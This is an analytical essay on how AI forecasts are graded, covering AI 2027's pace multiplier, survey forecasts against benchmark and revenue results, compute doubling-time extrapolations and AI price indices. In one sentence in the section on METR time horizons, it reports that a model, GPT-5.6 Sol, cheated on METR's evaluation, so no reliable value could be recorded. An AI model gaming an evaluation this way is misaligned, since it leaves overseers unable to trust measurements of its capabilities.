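In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that progress was at roughly 70% to 90% of the pace AI 2027 predicted, depending on the metrics and how they are averaged. They used 75% to project dates.

Some of the rise came from new data. By April, Kokotajlo and Lifland had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time of METR's time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively, citing new models and METR's newer task suite (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Revenue moved further ahead of the scenario in the spring. Lifland also judged valuations to be about on trend by then, because trades in existing shares implied that OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth slightly more than $1 trillion, although OpenAI's official valuation was lower.

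The list of predictions changed too. Lifland and colleagues removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025, and left out the computing budget of China's leading AI company for lack of data. They also estimated uplift separately for public and internal models, whereas they had previously graded one estimate against both predictions.

The published material can't separate these causes or show how much of the ten-point rise came from faster progress, because neither grading's text gives a score for the February list using August data. A rough calculation shows how large each effect could be. The February discussion covers five groups of metrics: benchmarks, time horizons, finances, uplift and compute. Suppose these had equal weight and averaged 0.65. Raising the valuation multiplier from 0.44 to 1 would lift the financial category from 0.80 to 1.08 and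 the overall average by nearly six points. Dropping the benchmarks would raise the average by 11 points if they had scored 0.2, close to the SWE-bench result above, but by only one point if they had scored 0.6. Dropping compute predictions that were on pace would lower the average.

Removing settled predictions makes sense if the aim is to measure the current pace, since a missed target from mid-2025 is weak evidence about the pace in summer 2026. But the multiplier is measured from April 2025, so it is supposed to describe the whole period since then. If graders drop early misses and keep the original baseline, the grade can improve simply because those misses are no longer counted.

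The multiplier can also rise because the comparison window is longer. The February grade of 65% put reality 110 days behind the scenario, and the August grade of 75% put it 125 days behind, so the lag grew slightly while the grade improved by ten points. If the two grades are comparable, reality covered 170 days of the scenario in the 185 days between them, which is 92% of the scenario's pace. That figure would be 78% if the August grade were 70%, and 132% if it were 90%, so the published range doesn't show whether AI was catching up.

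Graders also can't use a multiplier to score predicted events that didn't happen. The scenario's mid-2026 section describes a Chinese government that has brought its AI companies together and made computing power a priority. Lifland and colleagues saw little sign of this and counted the section as more of a miss than the early 2026 section, which had correctly focused on automated coding. The biggest numerical miss they found was on a survey measure of how much AI matters to the public, which had shown no progress.

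### How the grade moves the dates

AI 2027 puts the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence between the beginning and the end of 2027. Adjusting these dates for a different pace means dividing the time from publication to each date by the pace multiplier. The scenario was published in April 2025, 21 months before the takeoff begins in January 2027. At 65% of the forecast pace, those 21 months become just over 32, and the takeoff would begin in December 2027.

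| Pace multiplier | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 0.90 | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 0.84 | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | November 2028 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.60 | March 2028 | October 2029 |

The February data alone support starting dates from May to December 2027, depending on whether one uses the median of the individual predictions or the headline figure. Raising the grade from 65% to 75% makes the start four months earlier and the end seven months earlier. The end moves more because the same percentage applies to a longer period.

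The stretching assumes that the average pace so far will continue, but in February the AI Futures Project expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. It adjusted for this and moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The adjustment delays the start by about half a year, more than the change from 65% to 75% brings it forward. The adjustment doesn't include any speed-up from automated hardware research, which would shorten the takeoff.

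The grade had only a small direct effect on the group's forecasts. In August, Kokotajlo moved his date for automated coding one month earlier because of it. He also noted that it gave dates similar to those from time horizons, uplift and revenue. This agreement is some reassurance, but less than four independent methods would give, because the grade is partly an average of the other three.

### One month behind, or a third slower

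The first outside grading, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), came out in early October. It reported that the scenario's predictions for August had come true by the end of September, so progress was about one month behind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 82% on SWE-bench Verified, against a predicted 85%, and 62% on a computer-use test, against a predicted 65%. A few days later, another system scored 70% on the computer-use test.

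Some readers graded the forecast much lower using the same data. One pointed out that August was only about four months after publication, so hitting the targets in late September meant progress was 20% to 25% slower than forecast. Another calculated that scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen by two points a month instead of three, which is 33% slower. The same reader also made an estimate from only the previous four months, when the best score had risen by 1.8 points. On that basis, the target was almost seven months away and progress was more than 60% behind.

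They also disagreed about which scores to compare. The 82% came from a method in which the model makes several attempts and a scoring system picks one. Claude Opus 4.1 had reached 80% by the same method in August, but the AI Futures Project later used a score of 74.5% for it. On the straight-line forecast used above, the 80% score gives a multiplier of 0.62 and the 74.5% score gives 0.19, even though the model and month are the same.

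The computer-use test had also changed. The forecast was for OSWorld, but the new scores were for its corrected successor, OSWorld-Verified. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 28% on the original to 36% on the new version, while OpenAI's Operator fell from 38% to 31%. No single conversion factor would therefore make the forecast and the new results comparable.

The one-month lag and the 25% slowdown are equivalent in August 2025 but diverge afterward. Events that the scenario places in January 2027 would happen in February if the lag stays at one month, but around June if progress stays 25% slower. Five months of data can't show which description is better.

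Several readers of *Checking in on AI-2027* also thought these predictions were too easy to test the scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues made them only a few months ahead, and even sceptics wouldn't have expected much slower progress by August. One reader didn't expect events to diverge from the scenario until early 2027, when, in the scenario, an AI called Agent-2 nearly automates AI research. If a believer had given these results a 60% chance and a sceptic 50%, the results would multiply the odds in the believer's favour by only 1.2.

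Slow progress on a scenario's early predictions can count against it more strongly than early success counts for it, because later steps depend on earlier ones. But in February the AI Futures Project thought that even the end of 2026 would be too early to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

A scenario like this can also be expected to run fast. If every step takes its most likely time, the total will usually be too short, because a step can arrive years late but can't take less than no time. Lifland replied that the group had mixed likely steps with an overall sense of what was plausible, so this only partly describes how they wrote it. It would be fairer to compare the scenario with rival forecasts than with perfect accuracy. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasters had underestimated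 the pace of progress over the previous 18 months. A scenario that ran somewhat fast may still have been more accurate than their forecasts.

### "Situational Awareness" after one year and two

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness" was published in June 2024, before AI 2027, so its predictions have had more time to fail. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. He expected the computing power used for AI, adjusted for better algorithms, to grow about tenfold a year.

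Nathan Delisle's one-year audit in June 2025 checked the numbers behind that trend and found them roughly supported. Individual models fell up to half an order of magnitude (about a factor of three) above or below the line. That scatter is half of the growth expected in one year, so judging by a single model after one year could give a multiplier anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. After two years, the range would narrow to 0.75–1.25.

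A two-year scorecard from mid-2026 covered eight broader claims. Three were on track, one was wrong, two were open and two were too early to grade. Spending on AI had exceeded the prediction. The claim that freely available models would fade was wrong, since they were only about three to six months behind the leading ones. The claim about AGI remained open.

The second scorecard adds less to the first than the extra year suggests. It grades different claims, and its evidence for the growth in effective computing power is Delisle's audit from a year earlier, so both scorecards count the same result for that trend. The one clear failure also depends on how one reads the essay. On a narrow reading, the essay predicts that the most advanced models will stay proprietary, and they have. But Aschenbrenner's argument for guarding them as state secrets works only if rivals stay well behind.

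The scorecard stated in advance what would change its verdicts. The verdict on freely available models would be reopened if their lag grew beyond about 18 months for two generations in a row. The AI 2027 gradings have no equivalent rule for when to remove a prediction from the list.

### Ahead and far behind in November 2026

The next AI 2027 update, on 10 November, drew on METR's investigation inside Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario.

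A five-month lead nineteen months after publication means a pace about 1.26 times the scenario's. Research uplift was the scenario's worst grade in February, but a closely related measure is now well ahead. Some of the change was real progress, and some came from using a different measure. The February grade compared estimates of how much AI helped with software research, while the new one compares one company's overall pace with its earlier pace.

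Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the baseline for that earlier pace runs from March 2024 to October 2025. Including Anthropic's newest unreleased models in the recent period raised the estimated ratio of the recent pace to the earlier one from about 1.7 to 1.9. The group calculated that if 80% of the extra speed in a 1.9-fold pace comes from AI, AI alone accounts for a 1.7-fold pace. The same calculation gives only 1.24 at the low end of METR's range.

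Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to AI speeding up progress this much by November. All of its forecasters now expected an AI able to replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agreed that progress was well ahead of the scenario, but he put the chance of such an AI in 2027 below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting to one report.

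Eleven days later, a different measure led to nearly the opposite verdict. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared the scenario's 80% horizons with data on real work at two AI companies. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for faulty tasks and tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The scenario's horizon was more than 100 times as long.

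Slow progress can't by itself explain the 100-fold gap. METR had already measured an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out before the scenario. If METR's tasks and real research were on the same scale, AI would have made almost no progress in 20 months. Much of the gap must come from real research being messier than METR's tasks, which Naam acknowledges the scenario's forecasters had anticipated. The gap is a good reason not to treat the scenario's horizons as a description of real work, but it combines the effect of a wrong baseline with any shortfall in growth.

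Naam separately claims that real-world horizons also grew much more slowly than predicted between June and October. This is a better test of pace, though it covers only four months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides data for a longer comparison. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

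Fitting METR's type of success curve to the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 133 minutes in October, a doubling time of about five months. The same curves put the 80% horizon at 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. It grew less because the odds of success rose more on the longer tasks (by a factor of 3.6) than on the shorter ones (2.9), which made the curve shallower. Each curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% values lie well below the shortest tasks used in the fit. But the scenario's chart used the 80% level, where OpenAI's data support Naam's verdict on the pace as well as the gap.

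## Survey forecasts judged on a single closing date

Graders of AI 2027 could choose when to grade it, but whoever writes a survey question such as "What will be the best score on 31 December 2025?" sets the dates and the measure before anyone has seen the data. The verdict still depends on the closing date, because the best score on a benchmark stays flat for weeks and then jumps when a company releases a better model.

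The best score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified was 77.9% on 23 November 2025, according to *SWE-Bench Progression Timeline*. Claude Opus 4.5 raised it to 80.9% the next day. A forecast of 88% would therefore have been about ten points too high on the 23rd and about seven points too high on the 24th. Nobody setting a closing date a year ahead can know whether it will fall just before or just after a release.

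### AI Digest's survey for the end of 2025

AI Digest, which publishes explanations and demonstrations of AI, collected forecasts from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The questions covered five benchmarks, OpenAI's own risk ratings, the revenue of three AI companies and public concern about technology. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) gives the questions in full.

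AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through X and its newsletter, so they don't represent AI researchers or the public. Epoch AI, which analysed the results, reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, most of them five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

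The table compares the median forecasts with the results. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and the last column shows how many of those ranges contained it.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = strong human solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
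| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, mathematics | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

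On average, 77% of the ranges contained the result, close to the intended 80%. This is weaker evidence of good judgement than it looks, because the table contains only seven tests. More than 100 people gave a range for each question, but they all faced the same outcome.

When people answered also mattered. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, while the survey was open, with a reported FrontierMath score of 24%. That already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Of the 413 forecasters on the leaderboard, 138 had answered by then, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

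Some results were still uncertain after the closing date. Epoch AI first put the OSWorld score at 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%, which raised the forecast's error from 6.3 points to 12.6. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to "high", and the median respondent gave this a 30% chance. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the question unresolved, but Epoch's final table counts it as a yes.

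### The SWE-bench error in points and in months

The SWE-bench forecast was 7.1 points too high. AI Futures Project compares this with AI 2027's forecast for the benchmark, which was also too high. Most respondents who gave a range allowed for a result as low as 80.9%, so the miss is weak evidence against their individual forecasts.

Expressing the error in months requires an assumption about how the score rises during the year. The best score at the end of December 2024 was 62%. A straight line from there to the forecast of 88% reaches the actual record of 80.9% in late September 2025, so the record was 3.3 months behind at the end of the year. Starting the line at o3's reported 71.7% gives a lag of just over five months. Binksmith and colleagues didn't count that score, because o3 had taken the best of five attempts at each problem, but some respondents probably had it in mind.

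A forecaster may care more about how long the score took to reach 88%. The record rose by about 1.6 points a month in 2025, and at that rate it would have taken another four and a half months, until mid-May 2026. That date is an extrapolation, and a single strong release could have moved it by months. In its write-up after the year ended, Epoch AI noted that all the models it had run had together solved only 87% of the problems. Models evidently scored higher later, since AI Accelerator Institute's *8 stats that show AI got smarter faster than it got safer* reports a best score of nearly 100%. It also claims that the rise from 60% took a single year, which seems inconsistent with a record that went from 62% to 80.9% during 2025.

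People who forecast the same result later had an easier task, so their smaller errors don't show that they were better forecasters than the people who answered a year ahead. In late October 2025, traders in *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified*, a prediction market on the same question, gave a 59% chance to a score between 75% and 85% and a 36% chance to a higher one. The last estimate on Metaculus' *SWE-bench Verified performance at end of 2025* was 81.8%.

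### Revenue and an outdated starting value

The revenue forecast was the survey's largest miss. Respondents predicted annualised revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by 12. They saw figures of $3.6 billion for OpenAI, about $1 billion for Anthropic and $0.1 billion for xAI, a total of $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI figure dated from August 2024.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, scored her own answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had forecast about $17 billion, and she remembered the starting value, for the end of 2024, as about $4.5 billion. A friend who looked into it put the true starting value at about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI gets the same total by adding $5.5 billion for OpenAI and $0.9 billion for Anthropic.

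The correction can make the median forecast look worse or better, depending on what respondents meant. If they meant $16 billion regardless of the starting value, they were predicting slower growth than it seemed. If they meant that revenue would grow 3.4-fold, they would have answered $21.8 billion had they known the corrected starting value. The table measures the pace multiplier in doublings.

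| Reading of the forecast | Starting value | Forecast growth | Actual growth | Pace multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $16 billion | $4.7 billion | 3.4-fold | 6.5-fold | 1.5 |
| $16 billion | $6.4 billion | 2.5-fold | 4.8-fold | 1.7 |
| 3.4-fold growth | $6.4 billion | 3.4-fold | 4.8-fold | 1.3 |

On the last reading, the forecast is 28% too low instead of 47%. Cotra concluded that she had multiplied the starting value by a growth factor, and the same correction would raise her forecast from $17 billion to about $24 billion. Many other respondents who explained their answers also extrapolated growth rates. The outdated figure therefore probably explains a large part of the miss, but revenue still grew much faster than respondents expected.

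Cotra also considered whether forecasters had misread the question as she did, taking it to ask for total revenue in 2025, which was close to $17 billion. Epoch AI checked the 33 written explanations for this mistake and found only two that were clearly about the full year, while nine referred to annualised revenue.

The starting value for Cybench was also outdated. Respondents worked from a best score of 35%, but the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median forecast of 62% was 20 points too low. If respondents added an expected gain to the starting value, the outdated value could account for ten of those points.

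### A forecast almost overtaken while the survey was open

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Most of the superforecasters earned that title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a US government forecasting tournament (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that an AI model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The starting value was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, METR published a value of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos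 Preview. That was already above the public's median, and a value 10% higher would exceed the experts' median too.

The experts forecast continued growth. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between 20 April and 31 December means doubling every 216 days, close to METR's doubling time of 197 days since 2019. With the 131-day doubling time METR had measured since 2023, their answer would have been 5.8 hours.

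The starting value was also out of date. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, 13 days before the survey opened, but METR hadn't yet published its result for the model. If the experts had expected the same 2.3-fold growth from 3.1 hours, their median would have been about 7 hours. Much of the apparent jump came from a delay in measurement, so it doesn't show that AI achieved most of a year's expected progress in 18 days.

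If a question closes at the end of the year and counts only values published by then, it may exclude a model released in late December, however capable the model is. METR says that an evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, that publication can take much longer, and that it skips some models altogether.

In early September, the latest 80% horizon on METR's chart was still 3 hours 6 minutes. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June but could not add a reliable value because the model cheated. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially in November, so the final value will probably exceed 3.4 hours. However, the size of the experts' error depends on whether METR's new, longer tasks count.

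The verdict also depends on how METR estimates human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, changed the analysis in several ways and found that doubling times moved by less than 10%, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. If that increase applies to the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview, its value was between 4.0 and 4.6 hours, above all three medians. The starting value would rise too, so the adjustment would affect a forecast of growth much less than a forecast of a level.

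### Asking when a threshold will be crossed

Survey designers can instead name a performance level and ask forecasters when a model will reach it. The error is then measured in months or years, which makes forecasts for different benchmarks easier to compare.

This can reveal a large error that a fixed date makes look small. In another survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The 2026 forecast was at least 19 points too low, and the level expected for 2030 arrived more than four years early.

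Because the record can only rise, the probability that it is at least 8 hours at the end of 2030 equals the probability that a model reaches 8 hours by then. The answers that the institute's panel gave to the two kinds of question in 2026 can therefore be compared. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the 80% horizon would reach 8 hours by 2030. If those experts also expected 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, they thought the horizon would double about every seven months in 2026 and then only about every three years.

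Some may have expected such a slowdown, or a chance of a long plateau. A group's medians also needn't match any one person's view. But part of the difference may come from the wording, since people are more likely to extend a trend when asked about the end of the year and to think of obstacles when asked about a milestone. The superforecasters' answers were closer together. Their median date of 2028 implies a doubling every 20 months after 2026.

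Release dates affect threshold questions too. On a straight line from 62% to 88%, the SWE-bench record should have reached 80% around 10 September 2025. It reached 80% on 24 November, two and a half months late. The line reached 81% two weeks after it reached 80%, but the record was still just below 81% at the end of the year, when the delay was known only to be more than three months.

The main drawback is having to wait for thresholds that models haven't crossed. Leaving them out biases the results. Suppose a group forecasts that ten thresholds will each take two years. After one year, an exact error can be calculated only for thresholds that models crossed at least a year early. If there are one or two of these, the group looks far too cautious, even if the other eight or nine will take three years.

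A forecast with probabilities can still receive a partial score. If one person gave a 10% chance that a threshold would be crossed by the end of 2026 and another gave 40%, they gave probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 to it not being crossed. If it isn't crossed by then, the result favours the first person by a factor of 1.5. This is weak evidence, but the unfinished case doesn't have to be discarded.

Some thresholds may never be crossed, so a single median date can mislead. For artificial general intelligence, the institute asked separately whether it would arrive before 2100 and, if so, when. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would and, if it did, a median arrival year of 2050. The overall chance of arrival by 2050 is therefore half of 80%, or 40%. It probably reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, because the median expert put the conditional chance of arrival by 2065 at 75%, which is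 60% overall.

### Scoring at several dates

The other alternative is to keep the level question but check it on several dates. AI Digest's respondents gave values only for the end of 2025, so checking earlier dates requires assuming a path to those values. For SWE-bench Verified, the table uses a straight line from 62% to 88%.

| Date in 2025 | Forecast line | Best score | Shortfall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
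| 8 May | 71.1% | 70% | 1.1 |
| 31 August | 79.3% | 74.5% | 4.8 |
| 23 November | 85.3% | 77.9% | 7.4 |
| 24 November | 85.4% | 80.9% | 4.5 |
| 31 December | 88.0% | 80.9% | 7.1 |

The forecast was nearly right in May and clearly too high from August on, and this verdict doesn't depend on any single release. However, the early checks partly test the assumption that respondents expected progress to follow a straight line, when they might have expected slow progress in spring and faster progress in autumn. Asking them for a value at each date would solve this, but it would take more of their time, and many already skipped questions.

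Errors also repeat. If the record is five points behind in August, it will probably still be behind in September, even if progress has returned to the forecast rate. Suppose n errors have the same variance σ² and every pair has a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n,

so they carry as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent errors. With twelve monthly checks and a correlation of 0.8, that is only 1.2. Eleven more checks add very little evidence about the forecaster's skill, though they do show whether the year-end result was unusual.

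An early check on a forecast can give a useful warning if the forecaster keeps its limits in mind. In January 2026, when the longest 50% time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, Cotra forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. A steady path to 24 hours passes through about 5.3 hours on 5 February, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR measured about 12 hours for that model. Ten months before the forecast was due, Cotra (2026) judged it much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She warned against taking the measured number literally, and its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which put the steady path at the interval's lower edge.

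Predictions that something will happen by a deadline are harder to score early, because they can come true before the deadline but can't fail until it passes. *Hurtling through 2026*, a mid-year check of Cotra's predictions, counts one about AI-made visual novels as probably true already, so it can be recorded as a success in July. AI had clearly not yet met a harder goal, but Cotra had predicted that it would still fall short at the end of the year, so that prediction couldn't be scored until December.

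## Compute and price trends drawn from short periods

Many of AI Digest's respondents extrapolated recent growth. OpenAI had taken the same approach in 2018, using about five years of data. *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute (the total number of arithmetic operations) used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than tenfold growth a year. OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that this growth would soon stop, but it also warned that past trends can't show how long growth will last.

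### The systems behind the 3.4 months

OpenAI's main chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, is named after the systems at either end. AlexNet was an image-recognition network from September 2012. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, appeared in October 2017 and used about 300,000 times as much compute. That is 18.2 doublings in 61 months, or one every 3.4 months, so the two end points alone reproduce the published doubling time.

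The table repeats the calculation with other systems from the chart, using the compute estimates in OpenAI's appendix.

| First system | Last system | Months | Growth | Doubling time, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, September 2012 | AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 61 | 300,000-fold | 3.4 |
| AlexNet, September 2012 | Google's translation model, September 2016 | 48 | 14,000-fold | 3.5 |
| AlexNet, September 2012 | DeepSpeech2, December 2015 | 39 | 49-fold | 7.0 |
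| An image network, November 2013 | AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 47 | 270,000-fold | 2.6 |

Leaving out AlphaGo Zero barely changes the doubling time if the translation model takes its place, but that model's compute was partly a guess. OpenAI thought the production version had needed 10 to 100 times as much compute as the version whose compute it could calculate, and used a factor of about 32. Factors of 10 and 100 give doubling times of 4.0 and 3.1 months, respectively.

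Ending the series in 2015 matters much more, because it makes the doubling time twice as long. Most of the growth came in 2016 and 2017, when compute doubled about every 1.8 months between DeepSpeech2 and AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI attributed this to new methods and specialised chips that allowed far more hardware to work on one training run. Compute could grow rapidly while developers caught up with what the new methods allowed, without continuing at that rate in later years.

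Hardware costs also gave reason for doubt at the time. OpenAI estimated that the largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, and that the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. If chips had not become cheaper, a run using $5 million of hardware, with compute doubling every 3.4 months, would have needed $1 trillion of hardware after five years. Within two months of OpenAI's post, Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that growth this fast would soon become unaffordable.

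### Compute after 2018

Lyzhov (2021) found in *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening* that the compute of the largest runs had less than doubled in almost three years. GPT-3, released in May 2020, used about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. At the 2018 rate, the largest run by then would have used about 560 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. A calculation posted under Lyzhov's article puts AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II, at about 2 × 10²³ operations, roughly the same as AlphaGo Zero.

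Lyzhov concluded that the trend had ended around the time OpenAI published it. That is right about the 3.4-month trend, but the near standstill in compute afterward depends on starting at AlphaGo Zero, which was exceptionally large for 2017. Starting there flattens the later trend, much as starting in the hot year of 1998 did for temperatures. From the 2016 translation model to GPT-3, compute doubled about every eight months, or every 6 to 12 months given the uncertainty in the translation model's figure.

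A larger dataset covering 2012 to 2022, which puts exceptionally large systems on a separate trend, gives a doubling time of 5.7 months. Either that separation or the longer period is enough to explain the difference from OpenAI's figure.

At the 2018 growth rate, a training run would have reached about 8 × 10³⁰ operations by the end of 2024, 86 months after AlphaGo Zero. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post on computing trends, estimates that the leading models trained that year, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, may have used about 3 × 10²⁶. The extrapolation is about 27,000 times too high, and it would still be far too high if either estimate were off by a factor of two or three.

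The slower rate, a doubling every 5.7 months, also misses. Extended to the end of 2024, it gives a value 23 times too high when it starts from AlphaGo Zero and 11 times too low when it starts from AlexNet. The rate came from a line fitted to many systems, and neither of these two has to lie on that line. Extending a fitted growth rate from a single famous model can therefore miss by a factor of ten or more in either direction, even if the rate is about right.

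More recent growth has also been slower than in OpenAI's series. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, the computing power of the systems used to train frontier models is growing about 3.55-fold a year between 2022 and 2026, or doubling every 6.6 months. Epoch AI, in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, expects the growth seen since 2020 to slow, because larger projects take longer and investors will want returns before paying for the next increase.

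### Epoch's two rates for falling prices

Estimates of how fast AI prices fall also depend on the period measured. Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of reaching a fixed level of benchmark performance falls, and took the median across several levels. The median decline was 50-fold a year over the whole dataset and 200-fold a year in data since January 2024.

The price halves every 2.1 months in a 50-fold annual decline and every 1.6 months in a 200-fold decline. On a logarithmic scale, the second rate is only about 35% faster.

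The two medians may also cover different levels of performance. A level that no model reached before 2024 has no earlier prices, so it can contribute only recent data. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports individual declines ranging from nine-fold to 900-fold a year, so the median can depend heavily on which levels are included. Suppose prices at five levels fall 10-, 20-, 50-, 200- and 900-fold a year, at constant rates. The median is 50. If the two slowest levels drop out of the recent data, the median becomes 200, although no price is falling any faster. Showing a speed-up would require comparing the same levels before and after January 2024.

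### A price index with its own end-date problem

Epoch's figures follow the cheapest model that reaches a given level. Zhu instead estimates how the general level of list prices changes at constant quality. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text, and Zhu combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability score estimated from benchmarks. The equation is

log price = α + β × capability + month effect + error

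where β is the extra price that buyers pay for capability. The month effects trace the change in price for a model of the same capability. Economists call this a hedonic index.

In a revised version from November 2026, Zhu finds that the quality-adjusted price per token fell about 40% a year (0.51 in logarithms) from January 2025 to July 2026. Half of the total fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when companies released cheap new models. The table shows that the fall had stopped by 2026. Its second and third rows are calculated from Zhu's totals.

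| Comparison window | Annual change in log price | Annual change in price |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 to July 2026 | −0.51 | −40% |
| January to December 2025 | −0.89 | −59% |
| December 2025 to July 2026 | +0.09 | +9% |
| January 2025 to August 2026 (first version) | −0.73 | −52% |

The rise in the third row is not significant, since the interval for the total change over those months runs from −0.19 to +0.28. The last row differs from the first by only one month at the end. Ending in July was a sensible correction, because Zhu took the August prices from live web pages and the earlier ones from archived pages. The live pages listed many models that the archive had missed, and 462 of the 3,208 models appear only in August. If nothing else changed between the versions, August alone accounted for about a third of the fall in the first version.

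### The price of a completed task

A lower price per token doesn't always make work cheaper, because reasoning models use many more tokens. Suppose one model costs $2 per million tokens and uses 5,000 tokens for a task, while a newer one costs $1 per million and uses 20,000. The token price has halved, but the task now costs two cents instead of one.

Zhu estimates the price per task by multiplying each model's posted price by the number of output tokens the model uses to complete a fixed set of tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measured these token counts once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu applies them to every earlier month. About two-thirds of the per-task prices are for months before July 2026, so they rely on token counts measured later.

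The per-task data in the first version cover only 17 months. Zhu fits the price equation to a moving fitting window of W months, keeps only the price change between the window's last two months, and chains these changes into an index. The first W − 1 months go into the first estimate, which leaves 18 − W monthly changes and 19 − W points on the index, including the starting point.

Zhu stated before the comparison that he would use the longest fitting window that left the per-task and per-token series at least 12 index points in common. He used seven months, which leaves exactly 12, because eight leaves only 11. On that window, the logarithm of the price per task rose by 0.47 a year, while the logarithm of the price per token fell by 0.51.

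With a fitting window of 13 months, the price per task falls faster than the price per token. The longer fitting window does not necessarily make this result more reliable, because it leaves only five monthly changes for comparison, from March to August 2026, instead of the 11 under the rule. The two rates also describe different periods, because the 13-month series for tokens starts in January 2025.

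The August prices could explain much of the reversal. If they lowered the per-task index as much as they apparently lowered the per-token index, they would add about 0.9 a year to the fall measured over five months, but only 0.4 a year to the fall measured over 11 months. Zhu reports the 13-month result but doesn't treat it as evidence, which seems right.

### Whether the gap is established

In the first version, Zhu treats the difference between the two rates as established. The estimated difference is +0.98, with an interval from +0.02 to +1.95. Zhu does not treat the direction of the price per task as established. The 95% interval for the per-task rate runs from −0.45 to +1.39, which allows for anything from a 36% annual fall to a fourfold annual rise.

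The gap between the two rates is useful because both series use the same posted prices, so some errors in those prices cancel out when one rate is subtracted from the other. If both series cover the same models and months, the gap is the growth in tokens per task at constant capability, here about 2.7-fold a year. Each model has a single token count, so all of this growth comes from newer models using more tokens than older ones of similar capability. The gap can't show whether a company made an existing model use fewer tokens.

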